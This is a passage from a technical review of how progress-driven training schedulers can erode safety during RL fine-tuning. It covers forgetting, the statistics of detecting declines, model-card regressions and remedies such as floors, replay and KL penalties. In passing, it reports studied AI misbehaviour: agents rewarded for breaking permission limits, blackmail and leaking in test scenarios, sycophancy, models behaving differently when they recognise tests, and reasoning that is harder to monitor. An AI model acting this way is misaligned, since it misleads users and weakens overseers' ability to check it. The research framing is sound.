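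The experiment measures obedience to permission limits, not refusal of harmful requests. Because Shen designed the tasks to reward violations, the results show what training can do when such rewards exist, but not how common those rewards are in real training data.

### Distance from the starting model

The gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seems to come from how far each method moves the model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the distance between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ as

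$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ. In experiments with a small image classifier, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the parameters themselves explained much less, between 34% and 58% depending on the measure. For language models with 3 billion parameters, the distance explained 71%.

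Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written itself. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, 30% by one method and 10% by another. If training raises both in proportion until the model always succeeds, it uses the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%. Among all the ways to succeed every time, this one is the closest to the starting model, at a distance of $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$. If the model instead imitates examples that use only the second method, it also reaches 100%, but at a distance of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.3$. (These figures use the divergence with the two models swapped, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training finds the closest solution.)

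Several comparisons support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science questions with four algorithms. The two on-policy algorithms preserved earlier skills better, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data, but writing them only once, before training, was not enough. They ran GRPO with and without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on instruction following, so it can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

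Shenfeld and colleagues measured earlier skills in knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code, but did not test refusals. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) did measure safety in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained a Mistral model and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics under many settings. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, the lower its safety reward, and larger models lost less. This also fits the dispute over training settings, since a high learning rate tends to move a model further.

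Progress-driven schedulers don't control this distance directly. But moving prompts from a mastered objective to improving ones should increase it, because improving objectives cause many more updates. A developer could measure the distance during training without any safety prompts, but none of the schedulers described so far measures it when setting sampling shares.

### When distance is not enough

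Explaining the results for agents requires the direction of the change as well as its distance. Yang et al. and Shen both found large losses in safety behaviour even though they used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, which should keep the distance small.

Cho and colleagues describe the direction with a formula. They treat each response as following one of several patterns, where a pattern $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of solving the task and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the reference model, the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of each pattern by a factor proportional to $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The change in safety on that prompt is then

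$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated under the reference model. If successful patterns are neither more nor less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. In Shen's tasks, breaking the rule earns more, so the covariance is negative and training makes the model less safe. (Shen's reward is graded rather than pass/fail, but the same reasoning applies.)

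Cho and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety can change when success and safety are related, but it is too loose to be reassuring. The limit is the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance. On a prompt where training raises success from 50% to 100%, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because safety is a probability and can never change by more than 1.

The formula's more serious gap is that it treats every prompt separately. A mathematics run contains no harmful requests, so the formula predicts no change in how the model responds to them. In a real network, an update for a mathematics prompt changes parameters that the model also uses when responding to harmful requests. This could explain why the 32-billion-parameter model became less safe even though its reward depended only on mathematics.

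How securely the model first learned safety also matters. Later training can do more damage when the loss for the earlier objective is sharply curved, as in Ding and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Ung and colleagues found much sharper curvature for two of their three safety tasks than for the capability tasks. Across their tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, though that figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

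Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make safety more robust before the capability training begins. During the safety stage, they maximise the lowest average reward that any model within a certain distance could have. In practice, this puts extra weight on low-scoring responses, and for mild settings it is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the training more cautious. Models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning than models trained with ordinary GRPO. The method suits a run with separate stages. It doesn't say how much harmlessness data a mixed run needs once the score is flat.

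### What the safety tests cover

Whether researchers find a loss also depends on how closely their tests resemble the situations in training. Yang and colleagues' models would have passed an ordinary refusal test, because the problem appeared only once a search had begun. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless records of tool use raised its rate of misaligned behaviour to 15.5% in test scenarios about blackmail and leaking information. The researchers found no scheming in their other tests and no cases of a model pretending to be aligned, and they conclude that the misalignment appears only in specific settings.

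The agents in *Avalon-M1* kept refusing harmful actions but reported problems less often. A flat refusal score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it uses tools. Training on a larger share of refusal prompts may do little to help, because prompts that the agent always refuses give no reward gradient under GRPO. The harmlessness objective would instead need prompts in which the agent uses tools and can break a rule.

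### Conditions that make neglect harmful

Neglecting safety looks least dangerous in cases like the running example, where a model that is already safe trains on its own responses and is rewarded only for correct mathematics and code. The closest match is the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model in Cho and colleagues' study. If the running example's rate of unsafe responses rose from 2% in the same proportion as that model's, it would reach 2.8%. If it rose by the same number of percentage points, it would reach 6%. These rough estimates rely on one model, but they suggest a slow loss that a developer could easily miss, not a collapse. Most of the gain from safety training also persisted through a later helpfulness-only stage, which is consistent with this.

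The risk is greater when the run includes supervised training on other models' responses, especially long chains of reasoning, or uses a high learning rate. A developer then has good reason to keep some safety training even if the safety score has long been at 98%. The large rises in harmful responses after supervised fine-tuning all began from fairly safe models, so a high starting score offers little protection by itself.

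Neglecting safety objectives is most dangerous when the reward favours unsafe behaviour, and a progress-driven scheduler could increase that danger. As an agent learns that breaking a rule earns more, its reward on that task rises, and the scheduler counts the rise as learning progress. It would then sample the task more often and take prompts away from objectives that have stopped improving, including harmlessness. In Shen's experiments, a larger share of tasks that rewarded rule-breaking led to more violations after the same amount of training. Nobody has yet tested a progress-driven scheduler on such a mixture of tasks.

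## How a decline from a high safety score is noticed or missed

In the running example, the share of unsafe responses rises from 2% to a roughly estimated 2.8% to 6% once training for harmlessness stops. A developer has to notice this rise before correcting it. A test with a few hundred harmful requests would probably reveal a rise to 6% but usually miss a rise to 2.8%.

### How many prompts it takes to see a decline

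Suppose a model responds safely 99% of the time and a developer tests it on 200 prompts. The standard error of the score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{200}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. A real drop to 98% is only slightly larger than that. The model also has a 13% chance of a perfect score, which would suggest that there is nothing to worry about.

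To compare two scores reliably, each measurement needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates of safe responses. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change in safe responses | Prompts per measurement |
|---|---|
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 |
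| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 98% to 97.2% | 5,700 |
| 98% to 95% | 590 |
| 98% to 94% | 370 |
| 98% to 90% | 130 |

Detecting a decline depends on how many failures the test finds. If the failure rate doubles from $q$ to $2q$, the formula gives a sample size of about $23.5/q$, so the first measurement has to contain about 24 failures however safe the model is. A safer model needs a larger test to produce that many failures.

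Scores near 100% are less noisy than scores in the middle of the range. Detecting a rise from 40% to 41% in mathematics would take about 38,000 problems, but a developer can usually miss a change that small in mathematics without serious consequences.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose harmlessness falls from 98% to 95% over 20 checkpoints, losing 0.15 points at each. Detecting the loss between one checkpoint and the next would take about 140,000 prompts per measurement, but detecting the full drop by comparing the last checkpoint with the start of the run would take about 590.

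It also helps to give both versions of the model the same prompts, because this can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the later version fails on every prompt that the earlier one failed on, plus some others, and about 800 prompts are enough to tell 99% from 98%. More are needed if some failures appear and disappear at random between versions. Frequent testing produces more false alarms, because at this threshold one comparison in 20 shows a change when there is none.

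### Fewer prompts make the progress estimate noisier

A scheduler that uses training rewards as its measurements has a further problem, because an objective that loses prompts also loses precision. Suppose each training step has 300 prompts, and the scheduler compares the average score over the last 20 steps with the average over the 20 before. For harmlessness at 98%, counting one response per prompt, the error in the measured change is:

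| Sampling share | Harmful requests per 20 steps | Standard error of the change | Size of a three-point drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2,000 | 0.4 points | 6.8 |
| 10% | 600 | 0.8 points | 3.7 |
| 3.3% | 200 | 1.4 points | 2.1 |
| 1% | 60 | 2.6 points | 1.2 |

A three-point drop in the safety score is unmistakable when a third of the prompts test safety, but barely larger than ordinary noise when only 1% do. At 3.3%, the scheduler would have to average over 200 steps instead of 20 to regain its original precision, and the model may drift further in the meantime.

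GRPO generates several responses to each prompt, but these reveal less about the model's average safety rate than the same number of responses to different prompts would. If the model is always safe on 90% of harmful prompts and safe 80% of the time on the rest, eight responses to one prompt carry about as much information as 3.5 responses to different prompts.

Filtering can also distort the measurement. If the trainer discards groups in which every response is safe before it computes the score, a model that is 98% safe appears to be 87% safe, and one that is 95% safe appears to be 85% safe. The score the scheduler receives therefore falls by only about half of the actual three-point drop. The proportion of discarded groups is a much better signal because it falls from 85% to 66%, and a developer can log it with almost no extra work.

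A rule based on absolute learning progress counts this noise as progress, so a neglected objective regains some prompts because its score has become noisy. This partly limits the feedback loop. In the setup above, if mathematics gains two points between windows and code gains one, a rule that makes shares proportional to absolute change would, by a rough calculation, leave a flat harmlessness objective with about 15% of the prompts. A rule that rewards only improvements counts about half as much of the noise. Under either rule, the extra prompts result from poor measurement and arrive whether or not safety has declined.

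If a scheduler updates an objective's estimate only when it samples that objective, a lucky run of safe responses can also keep the estimate near zero for a long time.

### A flat score on one test and changes elsewhere

Adding more prompts to a safety test doesn't help if the behaviour that changes is outside the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but scores on separate audits did not. The same gap could probably hide a decline. If a scheduler keeps a few harmfulness prompts that resemble the developer's test, they may hold the test score at 98% while the model gets worse on other kinds of requests.

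A published comparison of Claude models shows a flat score and a falling one for essentially the same behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic ran the test once without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and once with the prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product.

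| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

With the system prompt, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 score within a hundredth of a point of each other. Without the prompt, the share of responses the grader counts as harmful rises from 3.1% to 5.3%, well outside the card's error margins. The score with the prompt is the relevant one for claude.ai users, but a developer who wants to know whether training weakened the model's own harmlessness needs the test without the prompt.

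Conversation length also affects whether a decline is noticed. On single harmful requests about child safety, Fable 5.1 was harmless 99.90% of the time without a system prompt. In longer conversations, where a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several turns, it responded appropriately in 84% of cases, compared with 88% for Fable 5. The margins of error are about five or six points, so this difference isn't evidence of a decline. But the results show that a model can score near the maximum on the easy form of a test while its score on the harder form still has room to rise or fall, and that the harder form can be too imprecise to reveal a loss of a few points.

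Models may also recognise tests. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in this line. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises the card for hardly estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score can stay flat while its behaviour in ordinary use gets worse.

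### Released models that became less safe on some tests

Developers sometimes find and publish regressions. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated content policy tests. It gives the change in violation rate in percentage points, so a plus sign means the newer model broke the policies more often.

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | Multilingual | Images with text |
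|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 preview | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 |
| General release | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |

In a table in the same card, a plus sign marks an improvement for tone and for following instructions while remaining safe. The instruction-following score rose by 30.1 points in the preview and 33.5 in the general release. Anyone who read every plus sign the same way would get either the safety results or these results backwards.

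Google attributes the decline to its focus on making the model follow instructions, and to newer models being more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have refused by mistake. Its staff also reviewed flagged responses by hand and concluded that the decline came overwhelmingly from false positives or from content that was not egregious, mostly sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing. Evaluators outside the development team, who keep their prompts secret from it, found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

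The card doesn't separate false positives from minor violations, so it is hard to judge how much of the regression was real. Grader errors can matter a great deal when scores are close to 100%. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and misses a fifth of unsafe ones, telling a 99% safety score from a 98% one takes about 5,400 prompts, compared with 2,300 without those errors. If the new model's style triggers more false alarms than the old one's, the measured score will fall even if the model is just as safe.

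The card's explanation for these results doesn't depend on a progress-driven scheduler. Rewarding a model for doing what users ask can weaken its refusals even under a fixed mixture, as the experiments with a helpfulness reward alone showed. A progress-driven scheduler might produce similar results, with one objective improving quickly while safety slips.

A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a more specific loss. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images, though it was generally on par on other image prompts. It also scored slightly lower on text involving harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. The scores measure the share of responses that are not unsafe. OpenAI gave no cause for any of these losses and promised further work.

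The card also gives conflicting results on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in tests on difficult conversations but better, with high statistical confidence, in early measurements on live traffic. Both results can be right, because the tests use long conversations close to the worst case, while live traffic is mostly ordinary. The live measurements are imprecise for most of the sensitive categories because bad responses are very rare in live traffic. By the formula above, if one relevant conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 235,000 conversations for each model.

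Claude models have had both broad and narrow regressions. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem. Anthropic attributes most of the gap of almost two points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make the injection safer. The grading is deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use.

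This describes how the model fails but doesn't explain what in its training led to the failures. Training may have traded some safety for helpfulness, since Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the test without a system prompt. But Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of them and was still harmless more often, so such a trade can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and judged Fable 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 in most areas, though somewhat easier to persuade with an academic or historical pretext.

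None of these explanations involves an adaptive scheduler. The cards compare finished models that may differ in data, size and many training stages, so the regressions cannot show whether harmlessness received less training during a run. They show that capable models can score worse on particular safety tests from one release to the next, even when large safety teams work on them.

### Released models that became safer

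Capabilities can improve without such losses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card from May, compares the model's safety results with those of Gemini 3 Flash and reports changes of −3.9 points on text, −2.6 on multilingual prompts and zero on images. The card states that the newer model outperforms the older one on safety, so the minus signs must mean fewer violations, as they did for Gemini 2.5. The model also improved from 49.6% to 55.1% on a set of programming tasks and from 62.0% to 83.6% on a test of multi-step tool use.

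The +0.8% for unjustified refusals on that card is hard to interpret. Its description concerns the ability to respond to borderline prompts, so a rise would be good. But it is also labeled "non-egregious", a term Google DeepMind otherwise uses for losses. In the summary above the table, Google DeepMind writes only that unjustified refusals stayed low.

Summaries can also be more positive than the numbers. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the model outperforms Gemini 3 Pro on safety, but its text safety result is +0.10%, a tiny increase in violations if the sign convention is unchanged. This change is almost certainly too small to mean anything. With a base rate of 2%, confirming the increase would take more than 300,000 prompts per model.

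The improvements at OpenAI in 2026 were larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every set of difficult safety prompts taken from real use. It also refused fewer harmless requests. Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts successful attacks by a factor of about 18. The only regression the card mentions for images, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for robustness.

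Part of such a gain can come from how developers choose the prompts. An old model will score badly on a test made of its own failures, and a new model with the same overall failure rate would score better because it fails on different prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models' low scores on a related test are expected because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat those models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also improved on the multi-turn tests, which used attackers unlike those in training.

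This selection effect also means that a decline on such a test deserves more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on difficult prompts drawn from cases where the company's existing models had not yet given ideal responses.

Replacing tests makes slow declines harder to follow, even when developers have good reasons to do it. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models had saturated them, and it had earlier replaced its older content tests with harder ones for the same reason. Google and Anthropic also revise their tests, and all three companies warn against comparing scores across cards. Each card usually compares a model with a few recent predecessors. Unless the developer also reruns the current tests on much older models, a loss too small to detect in any one comparison could accumulate over several releases, as it could over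 the checkpoints of a single training run.

A model that improves on nearly every refusal test may still get worse in another respect. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A scheduler that tracked a single safety score would miss both changes.

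### The sycophancy update

The case closest to the scheduling hypothesis is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, explains that the company had added new reward signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

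A reward can lose influence this way without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original reward scores a candid response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and a new reward scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the original reward has a weight of 1, training favours flattery once the new reward's weight exceeds 0.67. A scheduler that shifts weight to an improving objective could have the same effect gradually during a run. In OpenAI's account, however, people chose the new combination of rewards, and nothing suggests that they used an adaptive rule.

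The account also shows how a developer can miss a decline. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Those trials were unlikely to expose the problem, because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

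## Reserving training for safety: floors, replay, worst-task weighting and harder prompts

Developers can use better tests to detect when safety has slipped, but they can also build protection into a training run from the start, using several remedies that each solve only part of the problem. Floors limit how far a scheduler can cut harmlessness's share of training. Replay and added alignment data counter the drift itself. Worst-task weighting should return training to an objective that has fallen behind, and harder prompts expose failures again, so harmlessness no longer looks finished.

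### What a floor guarantees

A floor is a minimum sampling share. Under GRPO, a floor for harmlessness doesn't guarantee it the same share of the prompts that change the model, because a harmful request that gets eight safe responses has no effect. The table assumes the model solves half of all other prompts. It shows what share of the prompts that change the model would come from harmlessness under a 10% floor, and how large the sampling share would have to be to make that 10%.

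| Safe responses | Effective share under a 10% floor | Sampling share needed for an effective 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 98% | 1.6% | 42% |
| 95% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 16% |

A floor is still useful because the harmful requests it keeps in the data can reveal a decline and help correct it. But a very low floor may do little. For example, Li's floor of 0.05 did not prevent losses on easy arithmetic problems.

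Ramesh and colleagues measured the gap between nominal and effective shares. In one run, their weighting rule gave ARC, a set of pattern-finding puzzles, an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the batch after the trainer discarded groups with uniform rewards. ARC was the model's worst task, so most of the discarded groups were probably failures, but discarding uniform successes would reduce a mastered task's share in the same way.

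Their remedy is a sampler that fixes each task's share of the batch after filtering. It first sets how many useful prompts the batch needs from each task. It generates three times as many groups as the batch can hold, drawing up to five times as many prompts from tasks that lose many groups to the filter. If a task is still short, the sampler generates more groups for it, up to a set number of rounds.

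In the running example, with 256 prompts per batch and at most two extra rounds, the sampler would work well at 98% safety. The first pass would yield about 81 of the 85 useful harmlessness prompts required, and one extra round would supply the rest. At 99.9% safety, the sampler would use all its rounds and find only about 17 useful harmlessness prompts, or 7% of the batch. That is far more than the 0.4% under plain GRPO, but the trainer would have to generate responses to 2,300 prompts.

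Those last few prompts may also not have produced real failures. If a classifier wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, about half of the failures it finds in a 99.9% safe model are mistakes. A quota that accepts only failures would then train the model partly on these mistakes.

### Replay with a loss that still has an effect

Replaying mastered prompts under GRPO helps only with those the model has begun to get wrong. A different loss can make the others count too. One option is to store safe responses from an earlier version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and train the current model $\pi_\theta$ to imitate them. The expected loss on a prompt $x$ is

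$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) + H(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

The entropy $H$ does not depend on the current model, so minimising this loss minimises the distance from the earlier version. The expected gradient is zero if the model has not changed on that prompt, and it pulls the model back once it has drifted. The loss counters this drift before any response becomes unsafe. It also preserves the earlier model's faults, including any over-refusal.

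At Meta, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested replay with both kinds of loss in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on visual reasoning with GRPO. During this training, they replayed tasks such as locating objects in images, which has its own reward, and data that the model learned by imitation. Their method, RECAP, also reweights the objectives during training. LISA tests image segmentation, and the other two benchmarks test reasoning.

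| Training | LISA | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, fixed equal weights | 65.2 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Same, with a reference penalty | 65.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Replay prevented the decline in segmentation, but with equal weights it lowered reasoning scores by several points. RECAP appears to avoid that drop. However, none of the benchmarks tests safety, and Phan and colleagues do not compare the imitation loss with replay under rewards alone. They note that OpenAI had earlier mixed a pretraining loss into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to limit similar declines.

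RECAP is itself a progress-driven scheduler. It gives each objective a score $s = c + i$, where $c$ is the previous average loss divided by the current one and $i$ measures how unstable the loss is. It then weights each objective in proportion to $e^{s/T}$. Phan and colleagues describe a high $c$ as a sign of slow convergence, but their formula gives a high $c$ to objectives whose loss is falling fast. An objective whose loss is flat and stable scores about 1, and one whose loss is rising has a $c$ below 1.

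This does little harm at a high temperature. A flat harmlessness objective alongside two objectives that score 1.4 would keep 32% of the weight at the paper's setting of $T = 5$, compared with about 1% at $T = 0.1$. But the high temperature also makes the results harder to explain. After the first 100 steps, most values of $c$ were near 1 and the largest instability was about 0.3, so the weights differed by only about 6%. It is surprising that such a small adjustment, even after larger ones early on, would raise the MathVerse score by almost five points over equal weights.

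### Favouring the task that is furthest behind

Multi-Task GRPO combines the sampler described above with a rule that does almost the opposite of rewarding progress. For each task $k$ it computes

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad \xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big)$$

where $J_k$ is the task's average reward, $I_k$ is the change in its GRPO objective over the last step, and the weights $z$ are a softmax of the values $\xi$. A task gains weight when its combined score is below the weighted average, because its reward is low, its improvement is low, or both. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the reward.

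Ramesh and colleagues included the improvement term because, when they weighted tasks by reward alone, the weight of the worst task rose almost to 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. In their run, the arithmetic game Countdown, which the model was good at, got almost no weight for long periods.

The full method raised worst-task accuracy over GRPO by 16 points in a nine-task mixture and by 28 points in a three-task mixture. It beat DAPO by about 6 points in both. In the three-task mixture, GRPO scored 30.3% on its worst task and DAPO scored 52.6%, so most of the 28-point gain came with changes that DAPO already makes. Equal weights with the new sampler reached 54.6%, and adding the adaptive weights raised this to 58.8%. Adaptive weights without the sampler raised worst-task accuracy to 41.9% but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%.

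The weighting rule would probably not help harmlessness. In the running example with $\lambda = 0.2$ and steady scores, $s$ is 0.08 for mathematics, 0.10 for code and 0.196 for harmlessness. Harmlessness is well above the average, so its weight keeps falling. If the share of safe responses drops and settles at 95%, $s$ falls only to 0.19. The rule would not raise the weight until that share fell to about 45%, roughly the level of the other two objectives.

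The nine-task results fit this, since at low $\lambda$ the method did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Ramesh and colleagues want no task left behind, but the rule compares raw rewards, so it treats a 95% score in safety, which is poor, the same as a 95% score in mathematics, which is excellent. A developer could instead give the rule each objective's shortfall from its own target, which comes close to treating safety as a constraint.

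The sampler is more promising than the weighting rule because it also works with fixed weights. It could keep harmlessness prompts at a chosen share of the useful prompts, as long as the model still fails often enough to supply them. In the three-task mixture, the full method took about 10% longer per step than DAPO but reached 50% on the worst task in 39 hours, compared with DAPO's 98. The extra time per step could be much greater for an objective at 98% or above. Ramesh and colleagues tested only rewards that a program can check and left other kinds to future work.

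### Training the most easily damaged task last

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, order training tasks to limit forgetting. They first train a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of four tasks (code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing) and test every copy on all four. This gives a backward transfer for each pair of tasks, which is the change in log accuracy on one task after training on the other. They then train a single model on one task at a time, in an order chosen to limit how much later training reduces accuracy on earlier tasks.

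The resulting order was code, mathematics, question answering, then writing. Writing belongs last because training only on question answering had cut the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, while training only on writing had barely changed the question answering score (41.5 to 42.0).

The chosen order beat training on all four tasks together by a relative 6.2%, or about 3.4 points on the average of the four domains. It beat merging four separately trained models by 12.4%.

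By the same logic, harmlessness training should come late if other training erodes harmlessness. No later training could then undo it, and any failures that had built up would give its prompts a gradient again. But the erosion would barely change the method's measure, the logarithm of accuracy, which falls by only 0.03 when the share of safe responses drops from 98% to 95%. The logarithm of the failure rate would rise by 0.92. Li, Zhou and colleagues did not include a safety task. They also fix the order in advance, assuming that one task's effect on another stays constant throughout training.

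Ramesh and colleagues had less success with sequential training. Their model forgot earlier tasks, and the best sequential run reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for joint training with Multi-Task GRPO. They tried only two task orders and did not use measurements of forgetting to choose them. Even a good order fully protects only the last task from forgetting, and a safety stage at the end could damage capabilities or teach the model to over-refuse.

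### Adding alignment data to capability training

Many developers would simply add safety examples to the training data. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough when the examples are few and do not cover every situation where the model might go wrong. It compared seven methods on two problems.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well everywhere else, as an artificial test of whether a method can confine a change to one domain. To preserve good behavior outside medicine, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

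In the other, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even when it could produce the right ones. Here the protective examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

The seven methods were:

- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
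- a KL penalty for moving away from the original model on those examples
- a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of them
- removing the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient
- preference training (DPO) on aligned and misaligned answers
- two ways of restricting which parameter changes are possible (Safe LoRA and O-LoRA)

Simply mixing in alignment examples failed, and on the medical problem it even made the model slightly less aligned in general. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs on that problem. On the sycophancy problem, removing the conflicting part of the gradient looked best, and the KL penalty and the representation penalty also did well. The ranking is uncertain because the error bars were wide, even with six runs per method.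 Azarbal and colleagues add that a separate project using the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing.

The KL penalty may do better than mixing because it only trains the model to keep responding as it did before. Mixing trains the model to reproduce particular answers, which may differ from its own, and it can memorise a few hundred of them without staying aligned on other prompts. The usual KL penalty in GRPO is different because it covers only the prompts the scheduler samples. A developer could apply this one to a fixed set of harmful requests in every batch, so that the scheduler could not remove it.

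The protection extends only to situations that resemble the examples. On the sycophancy problem, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. On the medical problem, mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better than mixing in the original 300 examples.

These are harsher tests than most capability training, because the task data teach the bad behaviour. A little safety data may have more effect when the task is neutral. Yong and Bach restored most of one model's refusals with 50 examples of reasoning about safety. Neither study used reinforcement learning to train the task, so how much safety data a mixed GRPO run needs remains unknown.

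### An easy-to-hard curriculum for safety

Harder prompts address the cause of the cut in training, because they let a saturated objective show progress again. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a curriculum of this kind, Staged-Competence, for DPO training on pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

The curriculum first measures how difficult each pair is for the model. The model answers the prompt, and a text encoder compares its answer $\hat y$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe one $y^-$:

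$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

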